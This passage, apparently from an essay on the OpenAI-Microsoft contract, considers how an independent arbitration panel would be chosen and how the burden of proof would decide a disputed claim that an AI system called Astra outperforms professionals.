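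The panel's members would have needed to be independent of both companies and of other AI developers whose shares might move on the verdict. The companies could have used a method common in commercial arbitration, where each side names one member and those two choose a third. The contract would also have had to specify which company would lose if the evidence was unclear. Suppose the panel found that Astra outperformed professionals in 52% of the work, with a margin of error of four points. The panel would have rejected OpenAI's declaration if OpenAI had to prove it, but let it stand if Microsoft had to disprove it.
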